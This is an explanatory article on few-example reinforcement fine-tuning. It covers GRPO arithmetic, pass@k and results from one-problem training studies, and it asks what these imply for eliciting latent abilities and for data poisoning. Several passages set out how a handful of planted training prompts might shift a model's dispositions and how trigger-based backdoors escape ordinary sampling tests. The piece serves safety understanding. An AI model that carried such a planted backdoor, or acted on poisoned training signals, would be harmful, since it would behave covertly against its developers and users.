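# What few-example reinforcement fine-tuning implies for data poisoning and capability elicitation

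## How reinforcement fine-tuning works and what pass@k measures

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already write fluent text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and they usually train on thousands of prompts.

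*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raised a small model's scores on several mathematics tests by training it on a single problem. Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in situations that have little to do with the training example. This may help people find out what a model can do, since a small training run might bring out hidden skills. It may also create a security risk, because someone who slips a handful of items into the training data might change the model just as easily.

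How far either conclusion holds depends on what reinforcement learning does to the base model, the model as it was before that training. On the reweighting view, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often the model produces behaviour it could already produce. On the acquisition view, it can also build abilities the base model lacked. Much of the argument between the two views depends on how a training step works and on a statistic called pass@k.

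### Copying answers and rewarding samples

Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, trains a model to imitate example answers. A developer collects prompts and pairs each with an answer written by a person or a stronger model. Training then raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts and a way to score the answers the model generates. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's developer guide to a service it is now winding down, describes a programmable grader that replaces fixed correct answers. The grader can be a simple text comparison or another language model that gives a score between zero and one.

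*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each pair of prompt and answer has a direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. The update is the average of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the current model and the coefficient depends on the score. It can be negative, in which case the update makes the answer less likely.

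This difference matters for poisoned data. A supervised example contains the behaviour it teaches, so it can make a model more likely to write text that it would otherwise almost never write. A reinforcement learning example contains only a prompt and a way to score responses, so the behaviour has to appear in the model's own samples before the algorithm can reinforce it.

Most experiments on few-example training use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual checks: comparing a final answer with a known solution, running code against tests, and confirming that the output follows a rule, such as a required format. The reward is normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

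### One training step, with numbers

The most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an answer should earn. GRPO drops this network and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

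A step begins with the model producing a group of complete answers, called rollouts, to one prompt. The grader gives each a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the group has eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the step depends only on how the rollouts compare within the group.

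The update then raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones, in proportion to their advantages. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so an irrelevant paragraph in a correct solution is reinforced along with the useful steps. Training can separate the two only through repetition over many rollouts. As safeguards, the algorithm usually limits how far one step can move the probability of any token, and often adds a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

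With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on the success rate p within the group. Mroueh gives the closed form as √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the success gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. A rare success therefore gets a much larger advantage than a common one, which helps explain how training can amplify behaviour that a model shows only occasionally.

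A derivation in *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the expected update from a prompt contains the factor √(p(1−p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. The factor peaks at 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it is only about 0.1, because successes are rare even though each one is heavily weighted.

### When a group gives no signal

If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage has a numerator of zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A prompt whose rollouts all get the same score therefore contributes nothing to the training update through the reward.

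In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the probability that a group of G rollouts contains both kinds of answer as 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G, where p is the probability that a single rollout gives one of the two kinds. This probability shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. They ran into this problem when using GRPO to train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. In half of their groups of eight, every answer was unsafe, so the algorithm had no safe answer to favour.

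Uniform groups are common in ordinary mathematics training as well. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed a standard GRPO run, again with groups of eight, and found no variation in reward in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt with no correct rollout also yields no gradient under several related algorithms, including REINFORCE, the classical method from which most of them descend. OpenAI tells developers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model's performance on a task where its success rate is 0%.

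The condition applies only to the reward, and other terms in the objective can still change the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 problems that a small model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty, which mostly keeps a model from changing, dominated the update. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, can change a model more. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with only this bonus and no reward for correctness, its score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. By itself, a higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

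### pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy under random sampling. If each sampled answer to a problem is independently correct with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1−p)^k.

Pass@k became standard through work on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 hand-written programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any sampled program passed its tests. The model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

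Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula imagines every possible handful of k answers from the n available. C(n−c, k) counts the handfuls made up entirely of wrong answers, so the fraction is the share of handfuls that fail, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share containing a success.

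If two of ten sampled answers are correct and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers from the ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight wrong ones. The pass@k estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the formula for a known p gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. This second method is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

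Measuring pass@k with k above 1 distinguishes a model that can solve nearly every problem given enough attempts from one that can solve only a few, a difference that average accuracy hides. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, while another always solves one of the ten and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but the first has a pass@64 of 99.9% and the second stays at 10%.

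A pass@k score also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. In the Codex experiments, Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized model did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes a typical answer worse but spreads the attempts over more approaches. Comparing two models at one temperature can therefore favour the model that temperature suits better.

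### What pass@k says about training

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards maximizes the average probability of a correct answer, which *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out is pass@1 on the training problems. The objective does not include pass@k at large k, so *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) could use large-k scores to test whether training adds anything new, though other researchers dispute this use.

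During training, pass@G is also the probability that a group of G rollouts gives the algorithm a success to reinforce, since that requires at least one correct rollout. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026), for example, defines both the pass@k estimate and the advantages over the same group of answers.

In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 1,024 mathematics prompts from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The chance that at least one of eight answers was correct (pass@8) was 54.49%, and the chance that all eight were wrong was the remaining 45.51%. Groups of eight with both correct and wrong answers made up 53.54% of the total, and about 1% were entirely correct.

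The table gives the same quantities for a single problem at several success rates. Its last column uses 1,024 rollouts, the number Wang and colleagues sampled for their one problem at every step.

| Success rate per rollout | Group of 8 has a correct answer (pass@8) | Group of 8 has both kinds of answer | 1,024 rollouts include a correct answer (pass@1024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
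| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 90% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 57% | over 99.9% |

More sampling can thus overcome a low success rate, with more compute, but not a rate of zero. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a standard set of 17,000 mathematics problems and found that fewer than half yielded a correct rollout in 32 attempts. On the hardest problems, where pass@k was close to zero even for large k, training mostly stalled, though long runs still earned some reward on about 6% of them. When the researchers trained the model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until a chance success, after which the model improved quickly.

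Success on other prompts might in principle raise the success rate on a hard one. Qu and colleagues mixed easier problems into the training set. The success rate on the hard problems rose faster at first, then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved.

Pass@k indicates where reward-driven learning can start, but it is a poor guide to how far that learning will go. Dong and colleagues compared their original model with a copy first trained to match a stronger model's predictions. Their pass@64 scores were nearly the same, at 80.37% for the original and 79.98% for the copy. After identical reinforcement learning, the original averaged 51.90 on eight mathematics benchmarks and the copy averaged 59.18. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise defines a model's "reachability", or how far training under stated limits can improve it, separately from the scores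 of the fixed model.

### Few prompts, many rollouts

Few-example training uses only one to a few dozen distinct prompts, but it can still involve a lot of training. Wang and colleagues copied a single problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight answers to each copy, for a total of 1,024 answers, or rollouts, per step. Across the problems they tried one at a time, the best-scoring version of the model appeared anywhere between step 20 and step 1,940, after roughly 20,000 to 2 million rollouts on one problem. By comparison, one pass through the 7,500 problems of a common mathematics training set, at eight rollouts each, takes 60,000 rollouts.

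Such a run uses little information from outside the model. The developer supplies a question and a short answer, perhaps a single number, and the model generates all the reasoning that the algorithm then reinforces or suppresses. The arithmetic above shows why this can work. On one of the problems, the base model gave the expected answer in 6.3% of 128 samples. At that rate, about 40% of groups of eight samples include that answer at least once, or around 50 of the 128 groups in the first step.

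The same arithmetic limits what the result implies for security. In the one-problem experiments, the chosen prompt fills every batch. A single prompt planted in a set of 7,500 would receive only eight of the 60,000 rollouts in a pass, and the other prompts would also update the same weights. An estimate of how easily someone could poison a model therefore needs both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training.

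### Abilities, dispositions and poisoned data

An ability is something a model can do, such as solving a quadratic equation or writing French. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as answering in French whether or not anyone has asked for it. A model can have an ability without being disposed to use it. For example, a model that produces some behaviour once in a thousand replies has a pass@1000 of about 63% for that behaviour. It clearly has the ability, but hardly anyone would see it in daily use. An ability that is present but rarely shown by default is called latent.

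Elicitation means bringing out a model's latent capability through better prompting, drawing many samples or a small amount of training. It matters for safety because testing only a model's default behaviour can miss what a more determined user could get it to do.

GRPO works the same way for dispositions as for abilities. It reinforces whatever scores above the group average, and the score can measure correctness, politeness or refusal, as in the safety training that Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied. The no-signal condition also applies to dispositions, so rewarding a behaviour that never appears in the samples has no effect.

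Poisoning is adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer does not want. NIST, the US standards institute, lists it among the main classes of attack on generative AI, in a taxonomy that covers both supervised and reinforcement learning. If the poisoned behaviour is general, ordinary testing has a fair chance of exposing it. But it may also be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can behave just like a clean one, so drawing more samples from ordinary prompts may never reveal the difference.

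## What training on one or a few problems does to ability

Most of the evidence on few-example training concerns mathematical ability, though a single rewarded example can also shift a model's dispositions. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematical text. They drew 1,209 problems at random from a public collection, trained the model on all of them for 500 steps, and recorded its accuracy on each problem throughout. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied, because a model trained with GRPO learns only from prompts where its answers earn different rewards.

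The top-ranked problem asks what wind speed would put a given pressure on a sail. Before fine-tuning, the model usually reaches the last step, which is to take the cube root of 2,048. The correct value is about 12.7, which the model gave in 57.8% of its samples. The dataset lists 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer.

The main result came from training on a single geometry problem, ranked thirteenth. After 2,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts each, the model's score rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average over six mathematics tests. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.9%, while training on the wind and geometry problems together gave 74.8% and 36.6%.

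For these figures, Wang and colleagues used the saved version of each model with the best average on the six tests. Choosing a version by its test scores inflates the results a little, for large and small training sets alike. The ranking of problems mattered less than one might expect. They trained on each of 14 problems alone and compared the best MATH500 score that each run reached. Twelve of the problems raised the score by at least 28 points, including two of the four from the bottom of the ranking. The two exceptions were a problem whose listed answer was wrong and one that the model almost never solved.

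### How much of the gain is formatting

The grading program gives zero to any response that doesn't put its final answer in a box, a standard piece of mathematical markup, even if the reasoning is good. Before training, only about 60% of the model's MATH500 responses contained a box. In slides on the work, Wang and colleagues attribute much of this problem to endless repetition, which occurred in about 40% of the responses.

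To measure how much of the gain came from fixing this, Wang and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. Training on the 1,209 problems with this format-only reward brought the MATH500 score to 65.0% and the six-test average to 28.7%. In the published version, they credit the geometry problem with 8.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 points on the average beyond format correction. Formatting thus accounts for 77% of the total gain on MATH500 and 61% of the gain on the average.

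Training on one problem still matches training on 1,209, because the larger set also gained only 8.6 and 7.2 points over the format-only run. But the match is much less surprising, since both runs mostly taught the model to finish its answers, which does not take a thousand problems. The gain of seven to nine points from one problem still needs explaining.

"Format" means more here than putting the answer in a box. Wang and colleagues had a larger model check whether the right answer appeared anywhere in a response, boxed or not. By that measure, accuracy was 35.8% before training on the wind problem and 74.6% near the end, almost the same as the program's figures. So the untrained model had often failed to reach an answer at all, rather than writing correct answers in the wrong place. Most of the improvement came by step 60, when 97.4% of responses contained a box and accuracy was 69.8%.

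Training on some single problems gave no better results than the format-only reward did, and two of the 14 problems led to a score of only 64.0% on MATH500. Wang and colleagues also trained on just the last step of the wind problem, the cube root, which gave 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the full problem. They suspect that a problem with several steps gives the model more room to try different lines of reasoning.

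A worked example in the prompt can produce part of the gain from reinforcement learning without any training. With the wind problem and a model-written solution placed before each test question, the 7-billion-parameter version of the model averaged 37.4%, up from 22.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised the average to 40.2%. The smaller model gained less from the prompt, reaching 25.5%, compared with 35.0% after training. The effect also depends on the example; according to the slides, using the geometry problem in the prompt made scores worse. The slides suggest that future work may need to compare reinforcement learning with a format-only reward or the strongest available prompt.

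### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model learned to answer its one training problem almost perfectly within 100 steps, yet its test scores kept rising. Its average across the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when it trained on the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

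The geometry run gained 9.9 points after step 500 to finish at 35.7%, so its score at step 500 was roughly 26%, below the 28.7% achieved with the format-only reward. Any benefit from this problem beyond formatting therefore came after step 500, long after the model had mastered the problem.

That is odd, because a group of all-correct answers gives GRPO no learning signal. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued learning to the entropy bonus, which keeps the model's answers varied enough that one is occasionally wrong and gets a large negative advantage. Their measurements fit this account. The gradient from the reward did not vanish after step 100, and without the entropy bonus the test scores improved little beyond step 150.

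The model eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps when trained on the wind problem and 1,800 when trained on the geometry problem. By step 1,860, its answers to the wind problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, but the same model wrote normal solutions on MATH500 and scored 74%. Wang and colleagues guess, but have not tested, that the training problem limits exploration because the algorithm penalizes any new style of answering that makes the model get that problem wrong.

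### Which parts of the training do the work

Late improvement on test questions resembles grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, which steadily pulls the network's weights towards zero. Wang and colleagues therefore trained on the wind problem with different parts of the objective switched on, and recorded each run's best MATH500 score.

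| Terms in the objective | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Weight decay and KL penalty, no reward | 39.0% |
| Reward only | 71.8% |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8% |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6% |

Weight decay made no useful difference, which rules out grokking in its usual form. Most of the gain came from the reward, and the entropy bonus added about four points. The untrained model scored 39.6% when saved at the numerical precision the training software uses, so the 39.0% in the first row is not an improvement.

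The answer used for the reward does not have to be exactly right. Replacing the listed 12.8 with the more accurate 12.7 gave a score of 73.4%. A wrong label did more harm when the model could learn to produce it. The untrained model sometimes gave the wrong answer 4, so training could reinforce it, and using it as the label gave only 57.0%. An absurd number that the model never produced gave 64.4%, about the same as the entropy bonus alone.

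Wang and colleagues replaced 60% of the answers in the 1,209-problem set with random wrong ones, and the trained model still scored 71.8% on MATH500. With 90% of the answers wrong, the score was 67.8%, lower than after training on the wind problem alone, even though the set still contained about 120 correctly labelled problems.

### Transfer to other subjects

The gains spread across all of MATH500. Training on the geometry problem raised the algebra score from 37.1% to 89.5% and number theory from 24.2% to 83.9%. A training problem's topic did not reliably predict where it would help. Training on one number theory problem brought the number theory score to 66.1%, while training on a precalculus problem brought it to 82.3%. This would be expected if most of the gain comes from formatting, since an endless loop lowers scores as much in algebra as in geometry.

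The effect was smaller outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested the geometry-trained model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Its score rose from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easy part and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the hard part. Training on all 1,209 problems lowered both scores slightly.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took this transfer much further in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, using an approach they call polymath learning. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on a single problem for 140 steps, with 2,048 rollouts per step, and tested it on subjects from physics to sociology. Before this training, the model averaged 6.4% across the subject groups. Training on one mathematics problem raised the average to between 23.8% and 29.2%, depending on the problem, while training on a selected set of over a thousand mathematics problems raised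 it to 25.0%.

Li and colleagues got their best result from a problem they had other language models write. It combines biology, chemistry and physics by asking how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They chose it from a large batch because solving it draws on the widest range of mathematical skills. Training on it raised the average score to 30.8%. The physics score rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, compared with 11.6% after training on the thousand-problem set.

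The listed answer to this problem, 2, appears to be wrong. Using the constants given in the problem, two photons deliver about 598.5 kilojoules per mole, but the bonds need 600, so the correct answer would be 3. Li and colleagues accepted the listed answer because several strong models agreed on it. As with the wind problem, a small error in the label evidently did not stop the training from working.

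It is hard to tell how much of this transfer comes from knowledge or reasoning and how much comes, again, from giving a readable answer. The untrained model scored 5.1% in biology. Benchmarks of this kind test biology largely through multiple choice, where guessing among ten options would earn about 10%. Adding a worked prealgebra problem to the prompt raised the biology score to 40.3%, though the problem contains no biology. Reinforcement learning on the DNA problem brought the score to 54.2%. Prompting alone raised the overall average to as much as 19.4%, accounting for more than half of the total gain. The main comparisons include no run with a format-only reward, so the rest of the gain is an upper limit on how much the single problem improved reasoning.

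### Results on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the wind-problem experiment on several other models. The table gives the average over the same six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
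| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Training on one problem nearly matches training on the full set only in the two models with heavy mathematical pretraining and poor default scores. The "Instruct" version of the small Qwen model, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 1.5 points. With one problem, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to imitate long reasoning, fell further short of the full set's gain, but 16 problems closed most of that gap. Meta's Llama gained little from any training set, and almost all of its runs began to get worse before step 200.

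Changing the algorithm mattered less than changing the model. With Proximal Policy Optimization in place of GRPO, the wind problem took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 33.8%.

### What predicts success with scarce data

Prompted by the contrast between Qwen and Llama, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines which property of a model before reinforcement learning determines whether it can learn from a few problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained models from both families on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They picked the problems at random across difficulty levels, keeping only those that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

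They measured how long each model took to reach 99% of its highest training reward. With eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH500 in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned its eight problems in 55 steps but gained only 10.8 points. Llama needed at least 512 problems for substantial gains on the tests, whereas the size of the training set hardly mattered for Qwen models in mathematics and science.

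Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's answers stayed more varied than Qwen's, so it had not run out of new things to try. Instead, it lacked reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the written steps support the final answer. They had a language model judge this for each response. In mathematics, a large share of Llama's correct answers came with steps that did not justify them, which suggests that it was memorizing answers.

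The variety of a model's faithful responses distinguished the best learner in all three subjects. Faithfulness alone did not always do so, because in science nearly all the models' correct answers had supporting steps, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar shares of such answers.

To test whether faithfulness could be a cause, Rahman and colleagues prepared copies of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. They first trained some copies on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. Reinforcement learning on eight problems produced substantial gains only in the copies fine-tuned on full reasoning, and the earlier training on mathematical text made those gains larger. Copies fine-tuned on full reasoning also gave more faithful answers. The experiment shows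 that preparation can make few-example training work where it would otherwise fail. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because fine-tuning on long worked solutions changes much else about a model, including how long it reasons and how many problems it can solve.

After the training reward levelled off, Rahman and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gain at most 1.5 more points on MATH500. Wang and colleagues had found larger late gains with the same model. The objective that Rahman and colleagues describe has no entropy bonus, which may explain the difference.

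The mix of problems can also matter more than their number. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 100 to 500 computer-generated puzzles. On counting puzzles, the untrained model scored 31.3%. Training on 100 puzzles of mixed difficulty raised this to 44.2%, as did training on 500 easy ones. Training on 100 easy puzzles became unstable, and the score fell to 21.9%. On spatial reasoning, the model scored 56.6% after training on 100 mixed puzzles and 49.9% after 100 easy ones. On graph puzzles, easy sets did better, partly because the model ran out of room to finish its answers to hard ones. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

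### When the surprising results hold

Several findings in 2025 seemed to show that reinforcement learning can work with very little information. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three of them: that training on one example works, that random or wrong rewards still help, and that a model can learn from its wrong answers alone. They suspected that all three depend on how well the model can already do the task, which they measured with pass@k before training. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles as well as the usual mathematics. The Operation puzzles in the table require a model to apply newly defined mathematical symbols, and SynLogic is a collection of 35 kinds of synthetic puzzle.

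| Model and test | pass@k before training | Before training | One selected problem | Random rewards | Full set, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | high | 40.8% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | high | 27.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | low | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH500 | low | 32.5% | 30.3% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama, Operation | high | 60.4% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
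| Llama, SynLogic | low | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |

Training on one problem helped where pass@k was high and did not help where it was low, even though full training with correct rewards worked in every row. The model family alone does not explain this difference, since the same Llama model improved on Operation puzzles after training on one problem but got worse at mathematics.

The SynLogic rows are flawed because the selection method picked a logic problem that neither model solved in any initial attempt, so it could not have produced a learning signal. Because of this, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with two easier puzzles, which Qwen solved in 5 of 16 and 1 of 16 attempts. Both models soon mastered these puzzles and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types. This result is more informative because the models did learn from the single example. However, the runs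 lasted only 300 steps, and the geometry problem in Wang's experiments made its distinctive contribution after step 500.

Training only on wrong answers followed a similar pattern. Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH500 when trained only on its wrong answers, close to the 71.0% from full training. On SynLogic, the same method left it at 1.5%, while training only on correct answers brought it to 24.8%. When a model rarely succeeds, penalizing its wrong answers does little to steer it toward correct ones. Llama in mathematics is an exception. Despite its low pass@k, it gained 4.4 points from training only on wrong answers, compared with 6.1 from full training.

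### Random rewards and leaked test questions

Results with random rewards attracted attention in 2025 because they cast doubt on much of the evidence about reinforcement learning. According to Wu and colleagues, Shao and colleagues reported that random and even incorrect rewards improved Qwen models in mathematics but did not work on Llama.

Another team, led by a different Wu, proposed that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. To test this, they gave each model the first 60% of a question and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 21.2% of MATH500 questions and 33.7% of those from AMC, an American school competition. Llama did so for 3.8% of MATH500 questions and none from AMC. Some of Qwen's gains on these tests may therefore reflect better recall of familiar material.

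Leaked questions explain only part of the gains. Neither model could complete any of the Operation puzzles, yet random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on them. Wu and colleagues concluded that prior skill at the task matters more than contamination. In their results, formatting also seems to account for much of the effect on MATH500, where a format-only reward took Qwen to 55.3%, almost as high as random rewards did. Formatting cannot explain all of the effect on Operation puzzles, where the format-only reward gave 37.2% and random rewards gave 53.6%.

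In their slides, Wang and colleagues accept that contamination occurs but argue that it does not overturn the one-problem result. The comparison with training on 1,209 problems supports them, since both runs used the same tests. Evidence from questions the model cannot have seen is weaker. The 2025 edition of AIME, another American competition, is newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Training on the wind problem raised the AIME 2025 score from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one correct answer on a 30-question test.

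Rahman and colleagues later tested how much false feedback models can tolerate by replacing part of the answer key with each model's own most common mistakes. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models deteriorated in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. Training without an answer key worked much less well. Rewarding a model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting, and rewarding agreement among its answers helped only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models.

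Few-example training therefore works best on a model that already solves the task in some of its attempts, with reasoning that supports its answers. It gives weak or narrow results when the model seldom succeeds or reaches its answers without sound steps, though more problems or better preparation can still help. In the experiment that started this line of work, formatting accounted for about three-quarters of the gain on MATH500 and three-fifths of the gain across six tests. Only the remaining seven to nine points bear on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new.

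## The case that reinforcement learning reweights what a model already has

The weak results of one-problem training on tasks that a model seldom solves fit the reweighting view. Its supporters also argue from probability and information theory. Their case can be set out in steps:

1. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. The reward only settles which of them become more likely.
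2. If training also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, the best model it can reach is the base model with its probabilities rescaled by reward. An answer with zero probability stays at zero.
3. One problem, its answer and a checking program contain too little information to describe a skill such as algebra.
4. Training on one problem nevertheless raises scores across a whole subject.
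5. The skill must therefore have been in the base model, and training made the model use it more often.
6. Larger training runs use the same algorithm, so their gains are reweighting too.

Yue and colleagues reached the general conclusion in a different way, by comparing pass@k scores before and after training. The steps above have to be judged without that evidence.

### The best model under a penalty

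The penalty in step 2 is the KL term of the training objective. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from the trained model, where π is the probability that the trained model gives an answer and π₀ is the probability that the base model gives it. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

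where β sets the strength of the penalty. For any single prompt x, the best distribution over answers y is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by holding the prompt fixed and treating the probability of each answer as a free variable. The net gain per unit from slightly raising an answer's probability is its reward minus β × (log(π/π₀) + 1). At the optimum this net gain must be equal for all answers, because otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another would improve the objective. Solving for π gives the formula. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a second proof by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence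 between π and π*. That divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory work in the 2000s, and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

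With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,026 at β = 0.1. The table shows the effect on behaviours of different rarity, with a stronger and a weaker penalty for comparison.

| Probability in the base model | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.9955 | over 0.9999 |
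| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.69 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, a behaviour that appears in one of every hundred answers becomes nearly universal, while one that appears in one of every million reaches only about 2%. The optimal model is literally a reweighting of the base model by reward, so equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. If the base model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by trial and error, and both methods earn full reward, the optimal model also uses algebra nine times as often.

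### Where training departs from the formula

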